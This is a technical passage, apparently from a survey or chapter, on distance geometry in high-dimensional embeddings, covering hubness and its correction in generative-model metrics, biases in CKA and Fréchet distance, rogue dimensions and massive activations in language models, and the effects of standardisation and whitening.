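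A theorem by Newman and Rinott, which Radovanović and colleagues restate, gives a condition for hubs to appear when coordinates are independent and identically distributed. Let $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ be three draws of one coordinate, and let $\beta$ be the correlation between $(X-Y)^2$ and $(X-Z)^2$. A positive $\beta$ means that some values of $X$ are generally closer to $Y$ and $Z$ than other values are. If $\beta = 0$, the number of points that have a given point as their nearest neighbour follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, so there are no hubs. If $\beta > 0$, this count tends to zero for almost every point while its variance grows without limit, so a vanishing share of points are the nearest neighbours of nearly all the others. For Gaussian coordinates $\beta$ is $1/4$, and for uniform ones it is $1/7$. These limits hold when the dimension grows first and the number of points afterwards.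 If the number of points grows first, in a fixed dimension, the hubs disappear.

Following earlier work, Salvy and colleagues describe a density gradient as the general cause of hubs. A point's nearest neighbours tend to lie on the side where the data are denser, so points closer to the density peaks appear in more neighbour lists. Edges have the same effect, because a point near the edge of a cube has neighbours only on its inward side, and in high dimension almost every point is near an edge. The gradient is a property of the distribution, so collecting more data does not remove it.

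### Hubs in trained embeddings

Real data have clusters and correlated coordinates, and both affect where hubs form and how strong they are. In 50 public datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that hubs tend to lie closer to the centres of clusters than to the centre of the whole dataset. The skewness of the counts had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the number of coordinates and 0.80 with the estimated intrinsic dimension. On one dataset with 216 coordinates, shuffling each coordinate separately raised the skewness from 0.83 to 5.5. This shuffling destroys the dependence between coordinates but keeps each one's distribution. Principal component analysis left the hubs in place until it reduced the data below their intrinsic dimension.

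Hubs damage a nearest-neighbour vote when their label differs from that of the points that list them as neighbours. Across the 50 datasets, the total number of such mismatches had almost no correlation with skewness, but a correlation of 0.85 with how often points of different classes shared a cluster. High dimension concentrates the mismatches on a few hubs. A single mislabelled or badly placed hub can then cause errors across a large part of the test set, so the errors are not independent. Radovanović and colleagues improved nearest-neighbour accuracy on all six datasets they tried by giving these hubs a smaller vote. Removing the same hubs from the training set of a support vector machine, a classifier that models the boundary between classes, hurt accuracy more than removing random points.

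Salvy and colleagues looked for hubs in the encoders that researchers now use to evaluate image generators. They report how often the most frequent 1% of points appear in five-neighbour lists, relative to the average point, and the share of points that never appear. Without hubs, the first number would be slightly above 2 and the second below 1%.

| Encoder | Coordinates | Top 1%, ImageNet | Never listed, ImageNet | Top 1%, bedroom photos | Never listed, bedroom photos |
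|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 1,024 | 4.4 | 10% | 5.8 | 13% |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 5.7 | 20% | 12.9 | 28% |
| DINOv3 | 4,096 | 8.0 | 20% | 9.0 | 23% |

CLAP, an audio encoder with 1,024 coordinates, gave 4.9 and 9% on a music collection. The number of coordinates does not determine which encoder has more hubs, since Inception has more than DINOv3 on the bedroom photographs. Scaling every embedding to length one helped only partly, because trained embeddings do not spread uniformly over the sphere. It lowered the top-1% figure from 8.8 to 6.0, averaged over the encoders and datasets.

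### Two disjoint sets that look alike

Fréchet distance compares real and generated images with a single number. Other metrics separate *fidelity*, whether generated images look real, from *coverage*, whether they include the full variety of real images. Most of these metrics use a ball around each real embedding that extends to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. *Precision* is the share of generated points that fall inside at least one ball, and *coverage*, as usually defined, is the share of balls that contain at least one generated point.

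Salvy and colleagues tested such metrics on two sets that do not overlap. The real points came from a 60/40 mixture of two spheres, and the generated points came from a mixture with the radii and proportions swapped. Every metric should have been zero, but in high dimension none of the standard ones were.

Two concentric spheres show why. If 10,000 real points lie on a sphere of radius 1 in 2,048 dimensions, two of them are typically $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$ apart, because independent directions are nearly perpendicular. Even a real point's fifth-nearest real neighbour is about 1.36 away. A generated point on a sphere of radius 0.8 is typically $\sqrt{1+0.64} \approx 1.28$ from a real point, so it lies inside nearly every ball, and precision is close to 1 although no generated point is on the real sphere. If the generated sphere has radius 1.25 instead, the typical distance is 1.6, no ball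 contains a generated point, and precision is correctly zero. Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed identified this asymmetry in 2023 and proposed taking the lower of two scores, one from balls around real points and one from balls around generated points. Their fix fails on the mixture, where some generated points lie inside their real sphere and others lie outside theirs.

### Correction by local rescaling

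The remedy of Salvy and colleagues adapts a method from image retrieval. Let $\mu_i$ be the average distance from point $i$ to its $K$ nearest neighbours, and $\bar\mu$ the average of all the $\mu_i$. One pass replaces each distance by

$$d'_{ij} = d_{ij}\,\frac{\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\mu_i\,\mu_j}} .$$

A hub has close neighbours, so its $\mu_i$ is small and all its distances grow. If $\mu_i$ is 9 where the average is 10, they grow by about 5%, which in a concentrated space is enough to drop the point from most neighbour lists. Repeating the pass with the new distances brings the $\mu_i$ closer together. After ten passes, no $\mu_i$ deviated from the average by more than 0.17%. Earlier work on hubs had used only one pass, on the view that more would add too much computation for little gain. In the comparison by Salvy and colleagues, one pass lowered the top-1% figure to 3.1, while repeated passes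 lowered it to 1.7 and left almost no antihubs. Repeated passes did best on all 17 combinations of encoder and dataset.

Rescaling the real and generated sets together would make each generated point's score depend on the other generated points. The method therefore rescales the real set first, then chooses each generated point's scaling factor using only its distances to real neighbours. This could make any point look ordinary, however far it lies from the data, so the method discards a generated point if its factor differs too much from those of its real neighbours. The limit is the 95th percentile of the same discrepancy among real points. The method applies this check with two neighbourhood sizes, because a misplaced point can pass by coincidence at one size.

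With these steps, the scores in the disjoint test stayed at zero in every dimension. On a synthetic benchmark of 30 tests by Räisä and colleagues, the best fidelity metric passed 23 with the correction and 18 without it, and the best coverage metric passed 22 with it and 18 without it. For DINOv3 embeddings of ImageNet, the correction raised the correlation between the fidelity score and how often people mistook generated images for real ones from 0.67 to 0.82. Another test used guidance, a setting that makes an image generator follow its class label more closely, which should reduce variety and so lower the coverage score. As guidance increased, the coverage score rose from 0.64 to 0.83 without the correction and fell from 0.79 to 0.55 with it.

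These gains support the view that hubs had distorted the metrics, but the correction also makes the density of the real data nearly uniform, which discards information about which regions are common and which are rare. It therefore suits a test of membership but would not suit a diagnostic that depends on density. Salvy and colleagues also caution that the method works only with metrics that already limit the influence of outliers in the real set.

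### Hubs that carry meaning

Some hubs are useful. Nielsen and colleagues distinguished *nuisance hubs*, which result only from the geometry, from hubs that reflect something about the data.

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, by comparing a vector for the text so far (the context) with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. Nielsen and colleagues treated one minus the predicted probability as the distance between context and token, so a context's nearest neighbours are its most likely next tokens. They called a token a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 of 50,000 contexts. All five models had many hubs, and in every model and dataset some token was among the ten nearest for more than 10,000 contexts.

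The top hubs were commas, line breaks and words such as "the" and "and". Among hubs, the count had a rank correlation of at least 0.63 with the token's frequency in the text under study. For the model Pythia on a broad mix of documents, the correlation was 0.71 with frequencies from that mix but only 0.25 with frequencies from a collection of books. When Pythia's top prediction was a hub, it was right 39% of the time, compared with 28% for its other predictions, so removing these hubs would discard some of its more accurate predictions.

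Nielsen and colleagues also proved that this distance does not concentrate as the embedding dimension grows, unless the model's predictions become uniform. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because with a vocabulary of $v$ tokens the relative variance can never exceed about $1/v$, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 tokens. The limit is this low because nearly all tokens have a probability near zero and so a distance near 1. As with the 1,000 collapsed classes, the few pairs that matter, here those with the likely tokens, barely affect the relative variance.

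When Nielsen and colleagues compared contexts with one another by Euclidean distance, they found hubs in the neighbour lists of texts with unrelated meanings. Comparing vocabulary vectors gave hubs such as runs of spaces, control characters and word fragments, and neighbour-list counts did not follow token frequency. These hubs appeared even in the three models whose vocabulary distances did not concentrate. The sphere has concentration and no hubs, so a test for either effect reveals little about the other. The largest hubs' neighbour lists are a better guide to whether a correction is justified.

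### Centred kernel alignment and its baseline

Hubs distort comparisons between single points. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two embeddings of the same inputs as a whole, has a different weakness. Pass $n$ inputs through two networks, subtract the mean from each coordinate, and store the results as matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per input. The matrices may have different numbers of columns. Let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$, so that $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of inputs $i$ and $j$ in the first network. Linear CKA is

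$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}} .$$

CKA is the cosine between two networks' lists of $n^2$ inner products. It is a Euclidean diagnostic, even though its formula contains no distances, because the squared distances between centred points determine their inner products. A value of 1 means the two networks arrange the inputs identically, up to the rotations and uniform scalings that CKA ignores.

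With many features and few inputs, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated embeddings, where it should be near zero. Suppose both embeddings consist of independent noise, with 1,000 inputs and 2,048 coordinates. As before, the diagonal entries $K_{ii}$ are about 2,048 and the off-diagonal ones are zero, give or take 45. In the numerator, the off-diagonal products have random signs and cancel, but the 1,000 diagonal products are all positive. In the denominator, the diagonal holds about two thirds of the sum of squares, so CKA is about 0.67. The two arrangements of points do resemble one another, but only because distances have concentrated in each, making all the points nearly equally far apart.

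Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give a general approximation from earlier statistical work. For $P_1$ and $P_2$ independent features, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n+1}{P_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{n+1}{P_2}\right)}} .$$

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated embeddings of equal width would have a CKA of about 0.09 for 100 features, 0.43 for 768 and 0.80 for 4,096. Trained embeddings have correlated features, and for Gaussian embeddings with such correlations, the participation ratio replaces each $P$ in the formula. With the same 1,000 inputs, two unrelated embeddings with 2,048 coordinates and a participation ratio of 50 would have a CKA of about 0.05. The bias therefore grows with effective dimension and shrinks with the number of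 inputs.

Murphy and colleagues showed the problem in brain recordings, which usually have far more measurements than stimuli. They compared the layers of two image classifiers with recordings of people who looked at the same pictures, using 720 pictures for brain scans and 1,854 for magnetic recordings. They then shuffled the recordings so that each picture's activations were paired with the response to a different picture. The ordinary CKA score barely dropped for the scans and did not drop at all for the magnetic recordings. Without the shuffled control, a researcher would have reported a similarity that had nothing to do with the pictures.

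### Corrections for inputs and for features

The standard repair, *debiased* CKA, sets $K_{ii}$ and $L_{ii}$ to zero and adjusts the centring so that the numerator becomes an unbiased estimate. Chen and Qin's test for two groups similarly leaves out each point's distance to itself. Debiased CKA ranges from −1 to 1. In Murphy and colleagues' experiments, it was about zero for random and for shuffled data, and slightly positive for scans of early visual areas in the correct order. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language-model embeddings, adding noise or shuffling the inputs raised ordinary CKA but not the debiased version.

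Debiased CKA can instead underestimate similarity when recordings sample only some of a system's units, such as the neurons near an electrode. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If one recording samples $Q_a$ units from a population with participation ratio $\gamma_a$, and another samples $Q_b$ from one with $\gamma_b$, debiased CKA is roughly the true value divided by $\sqrt{c_a c_b}$, where $c_a = 1 + (\gamma_a-1)/Q_a$ and $c_b$ is the same expression for the second recording.

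With 200 units from populations whose participation ratio is 300, two perfectly aligned systems would have a debiased CKA of about 0.4. Chun and colleagues derive an estimator that excludes repeated units as well as repeated inputs, and in their simulations of this case it gave a value near 1. The correction matters for brain recordings and for studies that keep a random subset of a network's coordinates. A researcher who has every coordinate of a layer and wants to describe that layer has not sampled coordinates, so the correction would instead estimate similarity for a larger population from which they might have come.

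*Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves that, for some families of data, no estimator of CKA is unbiased over any range of true values. It proves a similar result for the squared Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two embeddings remain after the best rotation. The bias comes from dividing by estimated quantities. The paper instead proposes a squared distance between the two sets of inner products, which needs no such division and has an unbiased estimator.

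### Null calibration and the search over layers

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed a repair that works for any similarity score. Shuffle the inputs of one embedding, recompute the score, and repeat, 200 times in their experiments. The shuffled scores show what the score would be without any relationship, given the widths, the number of inputs and the shape of each cloud. Let $\tau$ be the threshold that only 5% of such scores exceed. The calibrated score is

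$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{s_{\max}-\tau},\,0\right),$$

which is zero for anything that chance could easily produce and 1 for perfect similarity.

A second bias comes from choosing layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two models with 32 layers each give 1,024 chances for a high score, so deeper models look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Calibrating each comparison separately does not help, because the maximum of many calibrated scores is still too high. Gröger and colleagues instead shuffle the inputs in the same way for all layers, take the maximum over all layer pairs for each shuffle, and compare the real maximum with the shuffled maxima.

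They used this to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that networks become more alike as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. They compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 image-caption pairs. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. If the coordinates were independent and both embeddings had the same ratio, the formula above would give unrelated models a CKA between 0.16 and 0.89 over that range.

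The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. For Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Gröger and colleagues describe the global trend as largely gone, though with a correlation of 0.45 some of it remains.

Calibration hardly changed the overlap between neighbours. *Mutual k-NN* is the share of an input's $k$ nearest neighbours that are the same in both embeddings. For unrelated embeddings of $n$ inputs, it averages $k/(n-1)$ at any width, or about 1% with $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$. Its correlation with ability was about 0.85 before and after calibration. A version of CKA that responds only to nearby pairs showed no alignment after calibration, so the embeddings tend to have the same neighbours but not the same distances to them. Gröger and colleagues therefore suggest that networks converge only on shared neighbourhoods.

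Hubs complicate this conclusion. If the same inputs are hubs in both models, for instance because a photograph and its caption are both generic, their neighbour lists will overlap more than expected by chance, even if the other neighbours have little in common. Shuffling does not reveal this, because it breaks the match between the hubs. DINOv2, one of the vision models in the comparison, has hubs on every image set that Salvy and colleagues tested, so repeating the measurement with rescaled distances would be a useful check.

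### Fréchet distance under different encoders

CKA compares two encoders on one set of inputs. Fréchet distance compares two sets of images under one encoder, and its value depends heavily on which encoder that is. In a form equivalent to the one that Lee and Kim give, the full formula is

$$\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2},$$

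where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the real ($r$) and generated ($g$) embeddings. Every term has the units of a squared distance, so the value grows with the square of the encoder's scale.

The estimate is also too high for finite samples, by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the number of images $N$ in each set. If two sets come from the same Gaussian with variance $s^2$ in each of $m$ directions, the true distance is zero, but the estimated distance is about $s^2 m(m+5)/(2N)$ when $N$ is much larger than $m$. With 25,000 images in each set and $s=1$, the estimate is about 5 for $m=512$ and 84 for $m=2{,}048$.

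In *HistoFID*, Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) measured this floor on microscope images of breast tissue. They split one collection in half, took 25,000 image tiles from each half, and computed the Fréchet distance between the two samples with six encoders. For each encoder, they then divided the distance to a second, public collection by that encoder's floor.

| Encoder | Coordinates | Floor (same collection) | Distance to second collection ÷ floor |
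|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon-v2 | 1,024 | 5.9 | 16.6 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 8.5 | 16.3 |
| CONCH | 512 | 14.7 | 17.4 |
| UNI2-h | 1,536 | 35.9 | 7.8 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 1,536 | 123.7 | 7.3 |
| Virchow2 | 1,280 | 175.2 | 7.6 |

The floors differ thirtyfold for the same comparison and do not follow the number of coordinates, because the encoders differ in scale and in how they spread their variance. Comparing raw distances across encoders is therefore misleading. The distance between the two collections was about 1,330 with Virchow2 and about 98 with Phikon-v2, but Phikon-v2 was twice as sensitive to the difference when each distance was measured relative to its encoder's floor.

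Bhat and colleagues measure disagreement between encoders with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. Dividing by the floor cut it from 1.19 to 0.13 for comparisons within one collection. That result is almost guaranteed, since the numerator and denominator then measure nearly the same thing. The comparison between collections is a stronger test, and there the coefficient fell from 0.99 to 0.42. Subtracting the floor instead removed only 2 to 3% of the variation, because subtraction leaves each value in its encoder's own units.

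The ratio still depends on the number of images, $N$. If the two halves of the collection are alike, the floor is only sampling error and halves when $N$ doubles, while the real difference between collections stays the same. A ratio of 17 at 25,000 tiles would be about 33 at 50,000, so ratios from two studies are comparable only if both use the same $N$.

*Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) applies the same idea to natural images, where raw distances under two common encoders differ by orders of magnitude. It divides the distance of the generated images by the distance of real validation images, then averages this ratio over several encoders. Some strong generators score better than real validation images under Inception alone, but much worse than those images when the average includes other encoders. The average still depends on the choice of encoders.

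Dividing by a floor puts encoders' scores on a common scale, but different encoders can still rank generators differently. Bhat and colleagues scored two generators of tissue images, PixCell-256 and CytoSyn, against the same real tiles. CytoSyn was closer to the real images under five of the six encoders. Under CONCH, for example, its ratio was 1.42 and PixCell-256's was 2.52. Under Inception-v3, PixCell-256 was closer, at 1.96 against 2.14.

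## When a few coordinates decide the distance

Encoders rank generators differently partly because each encoder gives some directions far more variance than others, and directions with more variance contribute more to Euclidean distances. As the first section showed, a direction with variance $v$ adds $2v$ to the average squared distance, regardless of how useful it is.

The average squared distance understates how much a high-variance coordinate matters. Which points are neighbours depends on the differences between distances, and for Gaussian data a direction with variance $v$ adds $8v^2$ to the variance of the squared distance. An example is an embedding with 768 independent Gaussian coordinates, where 767 have variance 1 and the variance of the last one grows.

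| Variance of the last coordinate | Its share of the average squared distance | Its share of the variation in squared distance | Standard deviation of squared distance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 5% |
| 28 | 3.5% | 51% | 7% |
| 100 | 12% | 93% | 17% |
| 767 | 50% | 99.9% | 71% |

When the last coordinate has a variance of 28, it contributes only 3.5% of the average but half of the variation. When its variance is 767, the distances are far from concentrated, but a nearest-neighbour search ranks the points almost entirely by that one coordinate. Good contrast between distances therefore does not prove that the distances are meaningful.

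### Rogue dimensions in language models

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found such coordinates in trained language models and named them *rogue dimensions*. They ran Wikipedia articles through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, which each have 768 coordinates per layer, and sampled 500,000 random pairs of tokens. Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so they could measure each coordinate's contribution to the average similarity. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed more than 99% of the average. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others averaged −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

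A large mean cancels out of every Euclidean distance, and even in cosine similarity, a large constant coordinate mostly raises all the values together. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore tested which coordinates drive differences between pairs. They removed the coordinate that contributed most to cosine similarity, recomputed the similarity of every pair, and squared the correlation between the old and new values. This $r^2$ is near 1 if the rest of the embedding determines which pairs are similar. It was 0.028 in layer 12 of XLNet and 0.046 in layer 11 of BERT. For Word2Vec and GloVe, two older models that give each word one fixed vector, it was 0.998 and 0.987.

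They repeated the test with Euclidean distance, this time removing the coordinates with the largest variance. Removing one coordinate had a milder effect in BERT, with an $r^2$ of 0.434 in layer 11 and 0.990 in layer 12. In layer 9 of GPT-2, $r^2$ was 0.990 after removing one coordinate but 0.002 after removing three. The published Euclidean figure for XLNet's last layer is again 0.028, but this is probably a copying error, because the Euclidean results for XLNet and RoBERTa match the cosine results to three decimals in every layer. The GPT-2 result alone shows that a few coordinates can determine Euclidean distances too.

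The values of these coordinates depended strongly on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the input, so two tokens could be close for that reason alone, whatever they meant.

### Whether the models use these coordinates

Similarity scores can misrepresent a model because they depend on rogue dimensions more heavily than the model's predictions do. Timkey and van Schijndel set one coordinate at a time to zero in the last four layers and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed over 10,000 predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity hardly changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. Removing a rogue dimension often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary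 one, but far less than its share of the similarity would suggest.

A later paper, *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025), qualifies this with a study of the last layer of eight newer models. Each model had between 4 and 38 coordinates, out of several thousand, that took extreme values on at least half of 50,000 Wikipedia passages. Setting all of these to zero at once cut next-token prediction accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% in Pythia-12B and from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B, but by less than half a point in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Zeroing the same number of random coordinates never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points.

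Removing coordinates together is a harsher test than removing them one by one, so the two studies do not strictly contradict each other. But most of the newer models clearly use their outlier dimensions, for the narrow purpose of favouring frequent words, which are sensible guesses in most contexts. When Macocco and colleagues kept only those coordinates in Pythia, the model predicted 195 distinct tokens instead of 7,504, most often "the". A distance dominated by these coordinates would group texts partly by how likely a common word is to come next, which could easily differ between two texts on the same subject.

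### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions have extreme values for most inputs, whereas a *massive activation* is a single value that is extreme only at particular tokens, such as the first one or a punctuation mark. To count as massive, an activation must usually have an absolute value above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median of the same token's vector. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 recent models on the same 5,000 texts and found massive activations in 20 of them. The models' largest values ranged from 122 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model to about 700,000 in Gemma3-27B, and model size did not explain the difference.

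The training procedure may explain more. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes earlier work in which a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with a different optimiser developed none of the usual outliers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that setting such outliers to zero badly damages some models and barely affects others, and that no clear indicator separates the two groups.

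*Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) shows the effect of very large activations on the geometry by comparing models whose largest activations differ greatly. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, and in models like it, one or two directions account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. Activations in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-7B never exceed 30 to 40, and in models like them, it takes hundreds of directions to account for that much variance.

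A massive activation can also make the distance between two texts depend heavily on their lengths. Researchers often embed a text by averaging the vectors of its tokens. Suppose the first token always has a value of 8,000 in one coordinate and the other tokens have values near zero there. The average is then about 80 for a text of 100 tokens and about 40 for one of 200. That coordinate adds about 1,600 to the squared distance between the two texts, even if they mean the same thing. It would add almost nothing if the texts were the same length.

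Whether an extreme coordinate distorts Euclidean distance depends on how much it varies. *Unleashing Diffusion Transformers for Visual Correspondence by Modulating Massive Activations* (Gan, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports both cases in image generators. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, one coordinate had a mean of −44.5 across the patches of an image and a spread of only 0.50, while the coordinate with the tenth-largest average had a mean of −0.18 and a spread of 2.36. The extreme coordinate gave all patches high cosine similarity to one another, but it adds less to squared Euclidean distance than the tenth one. In Flux, two coordinates had means of 40.7 and −31.6 and spreads of 4.0 and 8.5, compared with a spread of 3.2 for the tenth, so the extreme coordinates distort both measures.

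### Useful information in directions with little variance

Useful information can also get too little weight in a Euclidean distance, even without outlier coordinates. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify two features of its input, an easy linear one and a hard, highly nonlinear one, both perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%, so Euclidean distances in that layer mostly reflect the easy feature. The imbalance arises partly because networks learn easy features first, and it narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first.

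Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, define the *metric leverage* of a direction as its expected contribution to the squared distance between two independent embeddings. For an eigenvector of the covariance matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the leverage is $2\lambda$. A property may be easy to decode with a linear probe and still have almost no leverage, because the probe learns its own weights.

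Let $q$ be the state of the environment, described by $d_q$ numbers, and $z$ an embedding with $d_z > d_q$ coordinates. By their proposition, for any $\delta > 0$ there is a Gaussian embedding from which a linear map recovers $q$ exactly, even though the squared distances between embeddings and between states have a correlation below $\delta$.

The proof constructs the embedding. Fill $d_z - d_q$ coordinates with independent noise of variance 1, and store the state in the remaining $d_q$ coordinates, multiplied by a small number $\alpha$. Dividing those coordinates by $\alpha$ recovers the state perfectly. The squared distance is $A + \alpha^2 B$, where $A$ comes from the noise and $B$ is the squared distance between states. For a state whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, $A$ has variance $8(d_z-d_q)$ and $B$ has variance $8d_q$, so the correlation between $A + \alpha^2 B$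 and $B$ is

$$\left(1 + \frac{d_z - d_q}{\alpha^4\, d_q}\right)^{-1/2},$$

which goes to zero as $\alpha$ shrinks. With 192 coordinates and a state of six numbers, the correlation is 0.045 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

At $\alpha = 1$ it is still only 0.18. The embedding is then the isotropic Gaussian that SIGReg sets as the target for LeWorldModel, with equal variance in all directions. No direction dominates, but six informative directions out of 192 contribute little to the distance.

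### LeWorldModel and DINO-WM

Hu and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of DINOv2, a frozen pretrained image encoder, on five tasks: pushing a block into position (Push-T), moving a jointed arm (Reacher), handling a cube with a gripper (Cube), and two navigation tasks (Two-Room and PointMaze). For 1.12 million pairs of video frames per task, they computed the rank correlation between the squared distance in embedding space and the squared distance between the true states, such as positions and angles. They also trained linear probes to predict the state and measured $R^2$, the share of the state's variance that a probe explains on unseen frames.

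| Task | LeWorldModel, probe $R^2$ | LeWorldModel, distance correlation | DINO-WM, probe $R^2$ | DINO-WM, distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.923 | 0.13 | 0.867 | 0.70 |
| Reacher | 0.999 | 0.18 | 0.990 | 0.46 |
| Cube | 0.811 | 0.00 | 0.845 | 0.46 |
| Two-Room | 0.995 | 0.41 | 0.997 | 0.85 |
| PointMaze | 0.999 | 0.52 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

The probes do about equally well on both models, and on Push-T they do better on LeWorldModel, whose distances are much less informative. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.18 for Push-T, where the state has six numbers, and 0.14 for Reacher, where it has four. Both are close to the measured values, although the formula is for ordinary correlation and the measurements are rank correlations. For the navigation tasks, where the state has two numbers, it predicts 0.10, far below what Hu and colleagues measured. LeWorldModel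 must therefore give position more variance in those tasks or spread it over more directions.

A control experiment rules out missing information as the main cause. Hu and colleagues retrained LeWorldModel with an added network that had to predict the state from the embedding. On Push-T, the average $R^2$ of the probe rose to 0.984, but the distance correlation only reached 0.18. On Cube, the average $R^2$ was 0.992 and the distance correlation was 0.03. Their own training method, SCALE, acts on the distances directly and raised the correlation on every task.

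A better distance did not guarantee better planning. With one common search method, DINO-WM succeeded on 98% of Two-Room episodes and LeWorldModel on 83%, but on Push-T the rates were 52% and 64%. DINO-WM's predictions of future embeddings were about eight times less accurate on Push-T, relative to the typical distance between embeddings. The true state is also an imperfect standard, because the straight-line distance between two positions in a maze doesn't account for the walls.

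### Standardisation and whitening

*Standardisation*, which some nearest-neighbour evaluations already include, gives every coordinate mean 0 and variance 1, so all of them contribute equally to the average squared distance. This corrects the distortion caused by single extreme coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel found that it improved the agreement between similarity scores and human judgements of word similarity in nearly every layer of all four models, and that it worked better than their other corrections. Subtracting the mean alone did not help in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because the rogue dimensions there also have very high variance.

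But, as *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) points out, standardised coordinates can still be correlated, so the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix can be unequal. The four points $(7,9)$, $(1,3)$, $(5,5)$ and $(3,7)$ from the first section are an example. Both coordinates have variance 5, so standardising shrinks all the distances by the same factor, and the variance along the rising diagonal is still nine times the variance along the falling one.

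*Whitening* removes the correlations too. It subtracts the mean embedding $\mu$ and applies a linear map that turns the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into the identity, for instance

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

Whitening amounts to dividing the embedding's coordinate along each eigenvector by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue. For the four points, it divides the rising diagonal by 3 and leaves the falling one unchanged, which turns the long, thin shape into a square. The nearest neighbour of $(5,5)$ was $(3,7)$ before whitening, but afterwards $(3,7)$ is the farthest of the other three points.

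*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) notes that infinitely many matrices whiten the same data. They differ only by rotations and reflections, so all of them give the same distances. The squared distance after whitening is

$$(x-y)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-y),$$

the square of the *Mahalanobis distance* between $x$ and $y$. Any invertible linear map of the embeddings leaves it unchanged, provided that one recomputes $\Sigma$. Mahalanobis distance therefore meets the standard that Maithra Raghu and colleagues set for comparing networks, and it also inherits Kornblith's objection to that standard. If one whitens 500 embeddings with 768 coordinates using their own covariance, and a generalised inverse because $\Sigma$ has no ordinary one, all pairs end up exactly equally far apart, whatever the network learned.

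### How both corrections magnify noise

Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which enlarges low-variance coordinates even if they contain only noise. Suppose 100 independent coordinates carry information and have variance 1, while 668 carry only noise and have variance 0.0001. The noise supplies 0.07% of the average squared distance before standardisation and 87% afterwards, so the distances become less informative. They also become more concentrated, because the participation ratio rises from 100 to 768 and the standard deviation of the distances therefore falls from about 7% of their mean to 2.6%.

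Whitening does the same to directions. In *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026) prove that after whitening, the $k$ leading directions of a $d$-dimensional embedding hold exactly $k/d$ of the average squared length. They embedded 5,000 photographs with CLIP ViT-L/14, an image encoder with 768 coordinates. The 95 leading directions of these embeddings held 66% of the squared length before whitening and 12% after. For a DINOv2 model that also has 768 coordinates, the share of the 205 leading directions fell from 69% to 27%.

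Whitened embeddings are not Gaussian, so equalizing their variances need not give the strongest concentration. In the CLIP embeddings, the lengths of the whitened vectors varied about six times as much as Gaussian ones would. Ahnouch and Elaachak trace this to a scale that the low-variance directions share and that differs from image to image, much like the random factor $s$ in the earlier example. The scale is larger for unusual images. Whitened distances can therefore keep some contrast, but much of it reflects how unusual each image is.

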